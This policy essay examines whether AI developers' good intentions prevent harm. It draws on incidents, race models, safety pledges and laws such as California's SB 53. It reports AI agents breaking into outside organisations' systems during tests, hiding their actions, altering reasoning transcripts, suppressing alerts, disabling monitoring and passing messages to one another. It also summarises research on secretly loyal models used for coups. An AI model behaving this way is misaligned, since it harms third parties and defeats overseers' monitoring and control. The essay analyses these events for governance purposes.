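The attack surprised OpenAI, but the details don't suggest that it was unforeseeable. The company was testing these models because they might be good at hacking. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not switched them on for this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, and concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". That estimate benefits from hindsight, because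 OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the attack.

OpenAI had good reason to prevent this incident, which put its own secrets at risk as well as another company's. The incident is therefore strong evidence that wanting to avoid harm is not enough to prevent it. It is weaker evidence that developers lack the means to prevent such harm, because much of the information OpenAI needed was already somewhere in the company.

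Other developers then disclosed lesser incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same to three companies in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

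### Which harms better intentions could have prevented

A developer's sincerity matters more for some of these harms than for others. Wanting to avoid a harm would have helped very little if nobody foresaw it. If the people in charge went ahead despite a warning, better intentions might have made them listen. A company that knowingly accepted a risk could have chosen differently if it had cared more.

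The Gemini pictures come closest to a harm that nobody foresaw. Raghavan mentions no warning from staff in his account, and the company had been thinking about the opposite problem. Grok's praise of Hitler is mostly a similar case, since xAI clearly didn't want it. But xAI accepted some risk of offence when it told the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

OpenAI released GPT-4o's flattering update even though some testers had said the model felt slightly off, which makes it the clearest example of an overruled warning. The Hugging Face incident is partly an example too, because staff looked at an alert in June and let the test continue. But that alert was about activity on OpenAI's own network, and nobody seems to have predicted an attack on another company. OpenAI had also accepted some risk by testing hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

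OpenAI may not have foreseen the first cases of chatbots encouraging delusions, but newspapers were reporting them by the summer of 2025. It therefore accepted a known risk when it launched GPT-5 before finishing its tests for emotional distress. The decision may still have been reasonable, because delaying GPT-5 would have left people with GPT-4o. Clinicians later found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

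Grok's second scandal is a useful case for deciding what counts as an accepted risk. Around January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or partly undressed. The people pictured had not consented, and they and other users objected. xAI first limited the feature to paying customers, then announced within weeks that it would block such edits of real people.

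xAI had reason to foresee this kind of harm. Almost two years earlier, Google had listed sexually explicit images and depictions of real people among the known pitfalls of image generation, and xAI had already chosen to offer a "spicy" setting for sexual content. The company could argue that it had meant to allow adult content about imaginary people and did not expect so many users to target real ones, but a developer only has to foresee the kind of harm, not the number of victims. The later restrictions also show that xAI could have done more from the start. Without the company's internal records, nobody can prove that its leaders discussed the danger and decided to accept it, but the facts fit an accepted risk much better than a surprise. Better intentions would probably have prevented most of the harm in this case.

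The evidence for these classes is easy to misread. After a disaster, people notice the one alert that mattered and forget the many false alarms that staff rightly ignored, so an investigator may see a clear warning where there was only noise. Companies have the opposite bias, because claiming that nobody could have known makes them look better than admitting they knew and went ahead, and outsiders can rarely check the claim.

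The choice of cases is also biased, because releases that go well don't make the news. Readers can't tell from news of five failures whether there were ten releases or a thousand. Anthropic's review is unusual in giving a total. Of the 141,006 test runs it covered, six led to unauthorised access to real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Sharma and colleagues also started from a large sample of ordinary use, in which more than 99.9% of conversations had no severe potential to distort reality.

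Some failures also go unreported. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found incidents dating back to April. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper reported them. The public record therefore omits most successes and an unknown number of failures, so nobody can use it to calculate how often AI systems surprise their makers.

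Despite this bias, the cases show that developers' good intentions do not guarantee safety, though not how much those intentions lower the risk. Ordinary precautions could probably have prevented or shortened most of these failures, but companies often didn't take them, even with good reasons to.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time taken | Remedy | Class of harm | Support for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
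| Gemini pictures, 2024 | Users | About 3 weeks from launch to pause | Google switched off pictures of people | Unforeseen | Moderate: a well-meant correction caused the fault, but better testing would have found it |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Users of X | 16 hours | xAI removed old instructions and rewrote prompts | Mostly unforeseen | Moderate: strong on lack of control, weak on sincerity |
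| Chatbots and delusions, 2025 | Users and journalists | Nearly 4 months from a major press report to the main update | OpenAI retrained the model and added tests | Unforeseen at first, later accepted | Moderate: approval hid the harm, but measurement led to improvement |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Hugging Face, though OpenAI staff had seen early signs | About 8 weeks from first signs to discovery | OpenAI paused some training and extended monitoring | Mixed | Strong on the limits of good motives, weaker on the limits of foresight |
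| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | People in the photographs and other users | Weeks | xAI restricted the feature | Accepted | Weak: better intentions would probably have prevented most of it |

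## What leaders' intentions change, and how competition limits them

If better intentions would have prevented some of the known failures, they might also prevent future ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that developers' choices largely determine how dangerous AI will be, and that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. Many of his critics accept that he is sincere but doubt that any company can act on such intentions for long while competing with others.

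### The race to the top

Amodei does not think AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a terrorist can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people keep control of a model depends partly on how carefully the developer trained it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

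Amodei also describes how one company's good intentions could spread, in what he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy any safety research that Anthropic publishes.

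If this works, it partly answers the worry that four careful developers can't limit what a fifth may do. A company that would lose staff and customers by being careless has a reason to be careful even if its leaders are insincere.

The evidence for this is weak, because Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Safety frameworks, in which developers publish their rules for testing models and dealing with dangerous ones, may be an example. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were asking for such documents at the time, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs anyway.

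Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a company has the most influence when it is in the lead, and staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, which makes this a poor trade-off. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can exert some of the same influence from second place.

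### What sincere leaders have done

Sincere leaders can reduce risk by funding safety research, disclosing problems, and delaying or withholding a model. Developers have done all of these, though often for mixed reasons.

Anthropic's work on blackmail is good evidence that safety research can change how models behave. The company has since begun moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic pays for this research and also gives up the work those employees would otherwise have done.

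Some of Anthropic's disclosures have been awkward for a company that wants to be known for caution. It invited METR to look at its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but this is weaker evidence of its leaders' concern, because companies have to warn investors about serious risks whether or not their leaders worry about them.

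Both companies also paused some training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI halted work on its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed it under tighter controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies paused after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, when any company would have worried about lawsuits and its reputation.

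Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude is harder to explain by self-interest. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic released Claude the following March, saying that the model's lead over what the public could already use had shrunk. Waiting probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, but the public had a powerful chatbot within months anyway.

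### Deliberate abuse of power

Intentions matter most for harms that a leader would have to choose to cause. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how a few people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because enough of them refused. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, the plotters would need far fewer people.

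Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty could pass to later models and eventually into military systems. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

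Sincere leaders greatly reduce the risk that someone will use AI to stage a coup. The argument that sincerity sets no limit on harm is much weaker for this risk, because it depends on developers being unable to foresee what their models will do, and someone planning a coup knows exactly what they want the model to do. If a chief executive would never attempt a coup, that rules out one possible plotter, probably the best placed one.

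But outsiders still have to judge whether a leader is sincere, and a company can replace its chief executive. A decent leader also can't vouch for every engineer with access to the training process. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend precautions that don't depend on anyone's character. Developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful capabilities among several institutions. A sincere leader has good reason to accept these checks, so refusing them would be some evidence of insincerity.

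### A race in which everyone fears disaster

Most of the harms in earlier sections were accidents, and companies decide how hard to guard against accidents while watching their competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied this situation mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and taking precautions slows a team down. The model has five variables:

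- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- μ is the importance of capability compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 to 1. If the team wins, its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds if a rival wins.

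The team with the highest value of c − s wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. No team in the model is reckless or malicious by nature, and none prefers a disaster to any other outcome.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses precautions s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. The second team can therefore expect a payoff of almost s − Δ if it overtakes, and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It will overtake if

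s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

So the most caution s the leader can take is Δ/e, or full precautions if its lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.25, the limit would rise to s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

The risk of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ is 1 and e is 0.5.

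| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when skipping precautions matters more than skill. They were surprised that information also increases it. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to skip a test, while a team that doesn't know may not bother. This is a reason to be careful about what companies disclose, since news of a model's capabilities could intensify the race in a way that news of its faults would not.

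The model supports Amodei in one respect, because leaders' attitudes greatly affect the result. If enmity were zero, every team would take full precautions. But the result depends on how leaders feel about their rivals, not how much they fear disaster. A leader who believes a rival would handle the technology badly will act much like one with high enmity, so sincere concern about safety can make the race worse.

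The real industry, unlike the model, has no single finish line, and companies can make agreements or face regulation. Some safety work also improves the product, so it slows development only a little. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that each team knows how risky its own AI is.

### When one wrong judgement is enough

Developers who don't know how risky their models are face a different problem, even if none of them is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it the unilateralist's curse. They imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees in good faith and mentions it at a conference, and the discovery soon becomes widely known.

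Any of the scientists could act alone, so the result depended on whoever was most optimistic about publishing. The same could happen with AI. Suppose five well-meaning developers each have a model that would be dangerous if anyone could download it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A sixth, equally careful developer would raise it to 47%.

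Each of the five developers would need to cut its error rate to about 2% to bring the group's risk back down to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position give up some independence, for example by sharing their evidence, voting or deferring to a common authority. If the five developers released a model only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a dangerous release would fall below 1%.

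These figures depend on the developers' errors being independent, which they probably aren't. If all five always erred together, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10%, and voting would not reduce it. The curse also applies only when one release is enough to do the damage. When OpenAI released a model that flattered its users, other companies' users were unaffected.

Voting also has a drawback, because a cautious majority might block a release that would have done more good than harm. But the example shows why a developer's confidence in its own judgement gives the public little reassurance, even when that confidence is fairly well founded.

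### What happened to the promises

Anthropic's first safety framework included a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures to handle. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make everyone less safe, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).

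When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

Both companies may have been sincere, and Anthropic's argument may be correct. Their choices are roughly what one would expect from the race model, in which a team loses if it takes more precautions than its lead allows. But a pledge that a company can withdraw when its rivals speed up does not limit risk, because it fails under strong competition, when the public would most want it to hold.

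Companies have also kept joint promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average was 17% for protecting the files that contain a model's parameters. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some companies may have done more than they got credit for.

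A newer promise has President Trump's signature on it. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
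2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The meetings could help with the unilateralist's curse if the companies share evidence about dangerous models before anyone releases one. The outside auditor might notice something that an honest but mistaken developer missed.

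The weakness is that the auditor can report a problem, but only the company can stop the project. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

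Basu notes that on the day the accord was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth layers might have brought those warnings to the board, but the accord would still have worked only if the directors took them more seriously than the executives had.

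### Anthropic's six-week delay

In June 2026 Anthropic said that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or pausing AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

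In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explains why he now wants a slower pace. He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had started to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

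On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its parameters from theft. No incident prompted the delay, and he said that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

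It is some of the best evidence so far that a leader's intentions can slow a company down without a scandal or a law. It also counts against at least the simplest form of Giansiracusa's view.

However, the delay's effect on the industry's pace looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues while the pretraining run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. According to the same forecasts, this would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

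These estimates come from a model of a future nobody has seen, but simpler comparisons suggest the same conclusion. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, it would have to stop improving them for half of every year to return to its old pace.

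However, Amodei said that the delay was meant to make the next model safer and harder to steal. It could do that without postponing dangerous capabilities at all, so postponement may be the wrong way to judge it. Six weeks might be enough to fix a specific problem in the company's security, but it is much less likely to produce a dependable way of aligning superintelligence, which Lifland thinks will take many years of slower development.

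In a discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had given up much, or had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that somebody inside the company would probably reveal it. Investors don't seem to have minded the pause. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and their price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

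The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85 and insists that the driver should stop.

### Staff who left

Two insiders at AI companies resigned in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

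The Straits Times reports that Coxon considers Anthropic's efforts genuine but thinks no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses people unless governments step in or developers slow down together. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but continue because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves despite the risk.

Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), though Anthropic had recently said that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research: "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic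 was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI had more to do with its habits. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches before he resigned in October. He argued in an essay in The Atlantic that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

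Robinson also criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures. Both can be true, because a company can keep improving its safeguards and still learn about each new danger by encountering it.

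People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and thousands of their colleagues stayed. But Robinson knew better than almost anyone what OpenAI checked before a launch, and Hubinger agreed with Coxon while still working for Anthropic. Staff who speak out may risk their careers, which is one reason some lawmakers want to protect them.

### Whether careful people should stay

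In a letter on 8 October to people he had trained and people who had trained on his work, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. He wrote that AI researchers had predicted, years or even decades ago, most of the harms now appearing. If he is right, the companies' problem is often that they fail to act on such predictions, and sincere employees have not been able to change that.

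The effect of a departure depends on the job. The company may build more capable models a little more slowly after a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, whereas losing someone like Robinson may mean that the next safety report has a less demanding editor. Amodei's race to the top also relies on people who choose their employers for safety reasons. Companies have a reason to listen to such people because they might leave, but they lose much of that influence once they do.

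The usual reply to Bengio is that if careful developers and their staff gave up, they would leave the field to careless ones. RogerDearnaley, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

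The reply is strong if withdrawing would change nothing except who wins. Let w be the chance that the careful company gets there first. If it stays in the race, the risk of disaster is

0.2w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 − 0.2w

At w = 0.5 this is 30%, compared with 40% if the company drops out. But according to the race model, one fewer competitor could let the others take more precautions. If dropping out reduced their risk from 40% to 30%, the company would need a better than even chance of winning to justify staying. It would also have to be right that it is more careful than its rivals, whose leaders may well believe the same of their own companies.

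A company can also keep competing while asking governments to slow every developer down, which would let it take more care without falling behind. In late July 2026, Amodei joined more than 1,000 technology workers in asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI had argued in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules and safeguards.

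## Reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers

Government rules for frontier developers so far mostly concern disclosure. California, New York and the European Union all require them to explain how they manage the gravest risks and to report serious incidents. A company that fails to disclose this may be fined, so the public depends less on the company's motives, but it still depends heavily on what the company knows.

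### What companies must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A developer may still change its framework, even to drop a promise like Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

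SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators when they release a new model. The law also covers internal use, when a company runs a model itself before or without releasing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

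Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include:

- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

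SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than SB 53's, at 72 hours. The Act is much milder than the bill New York's legislature first passed, which allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New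 York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation under the Act at $1 million. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027 and will require outside audits from 2028.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (*Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

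| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Covered |
| New York, RAISE | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Covered for incidents |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly covered |

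It is unclear whether the EU's reporting rules cover models used only inside a company. The Code's reporting commitment applies throughout a model's life, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A company could argue that this exempts an unreleased research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

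### Duties that depend on noticing

Under all three laws, the developer must both notice the problem and disclose it. Officials then have only limited powers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to other agencies, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company failed to report, but SB 53 gives neither the power to stop a model.

SB 53 is poorly suited to honest error because several of its rules depend on what the developer knows or could have known. A risk must be "foreseeable" to count as catastrophic. The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline would not have helped during the week when OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face (Stimson, 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

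SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exemption is fair, since without it companies would say as little as possible. But it also allows a developer who reasonably but wrongly believes its model is safe to tell the public so. New York's legislature accepted a similar limit in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, acknowledging that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

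Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This is a little harsh, because a company must also follow its framework and publish the results of its assessments. Those results could help outsiders judge a developer's knowledge as well as its motives, since people can compare the dangers a company reported before a model's release with what happened afterward. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53's main purpose as producing such evidence for future policy.

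Noticing problems is also getting harder. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the AI tools investigators used to review the records of OpenAI's agents were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

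### The first year of SB 53

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of SB 53, and that California decided it did not meet the threshold for a report. This is unsurprising under the law's definitions, since nobody died or was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents' efforts to hide what they had done come closest to a reportable incident, but deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

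OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that no other major developer had yet asked for changes to the law. The request is some evidence of sincerity, since the new duty would apply to OpenAI's own worst known failure. However, OpenAI defined the new reportable incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

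California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, but under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is correct, investigators used a subpoena or the threat of one to uncover more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

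Outsiders can't yet tell how well companies comply with SB 53's duty to report incidents, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state won't produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has already concluded that the law is too weak. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

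### What whistleblowers can add

An employee may notice a danger that the company's leaders have missed or dismissed. Whistleblower protection gives that employee a way to tell the authorities, so it can work even when the leaders mean well but are mistaken.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The employee may report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not forbid such a report by contract or punish anyone for making it. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

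Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter. As with the board committee in the White House accord, warnings can then reach directors even if executives dismiss them.

But SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law would probably have covered David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, but not Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, but a model can be dangerous without its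 developer breaking any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who take their concerns to journalists.

Sources disagree on whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists it as one of the few frameworks without such protection, while the National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation. The National Law Review's account seems to be based on the text before the final amendments. New York's general labour law does protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU has gone further by applying its existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. That directive also covers contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances protects people who go public.

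Reporting duties and whistleblower protections don't help when nobody inside the company recognises the danger. The staff who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had no specific danger to report. A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another in May, but the law could have helped only if someone on that team had recognised the messages as a sign of serious danger.

### How aviation and medicine find out

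Medicine regulators don't rely on manufacturers to notice every problem, because trials before approval are too small to reveal them all. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as 1 in 1,000 patients, by the 3/n rule. In the United States, doctors, pharmacists and patients can therefore report suspected side effects directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

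A manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug must report it to the FDA within 15 days, the same period as in SB 53. It must do so even if it sincerely believes that the drug is safe and did not cause the reaction.

Such reports work best for unusual harms. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common in older people that doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a clinical trial showed the risk. The FDA has since built a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and medical records for patterns that no single doctor would see. Harm from chatbots to users' mental health is also hard to spot, because mental health problems are common.

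People in aviation report near misses as well as accidents. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The United States then set up a system that lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report problems confidentially. NASA runs it, removes the names and shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. After an accident, independent investigators can also examine the flight recorders, which store data whether or not anyone on board noticed a fault.

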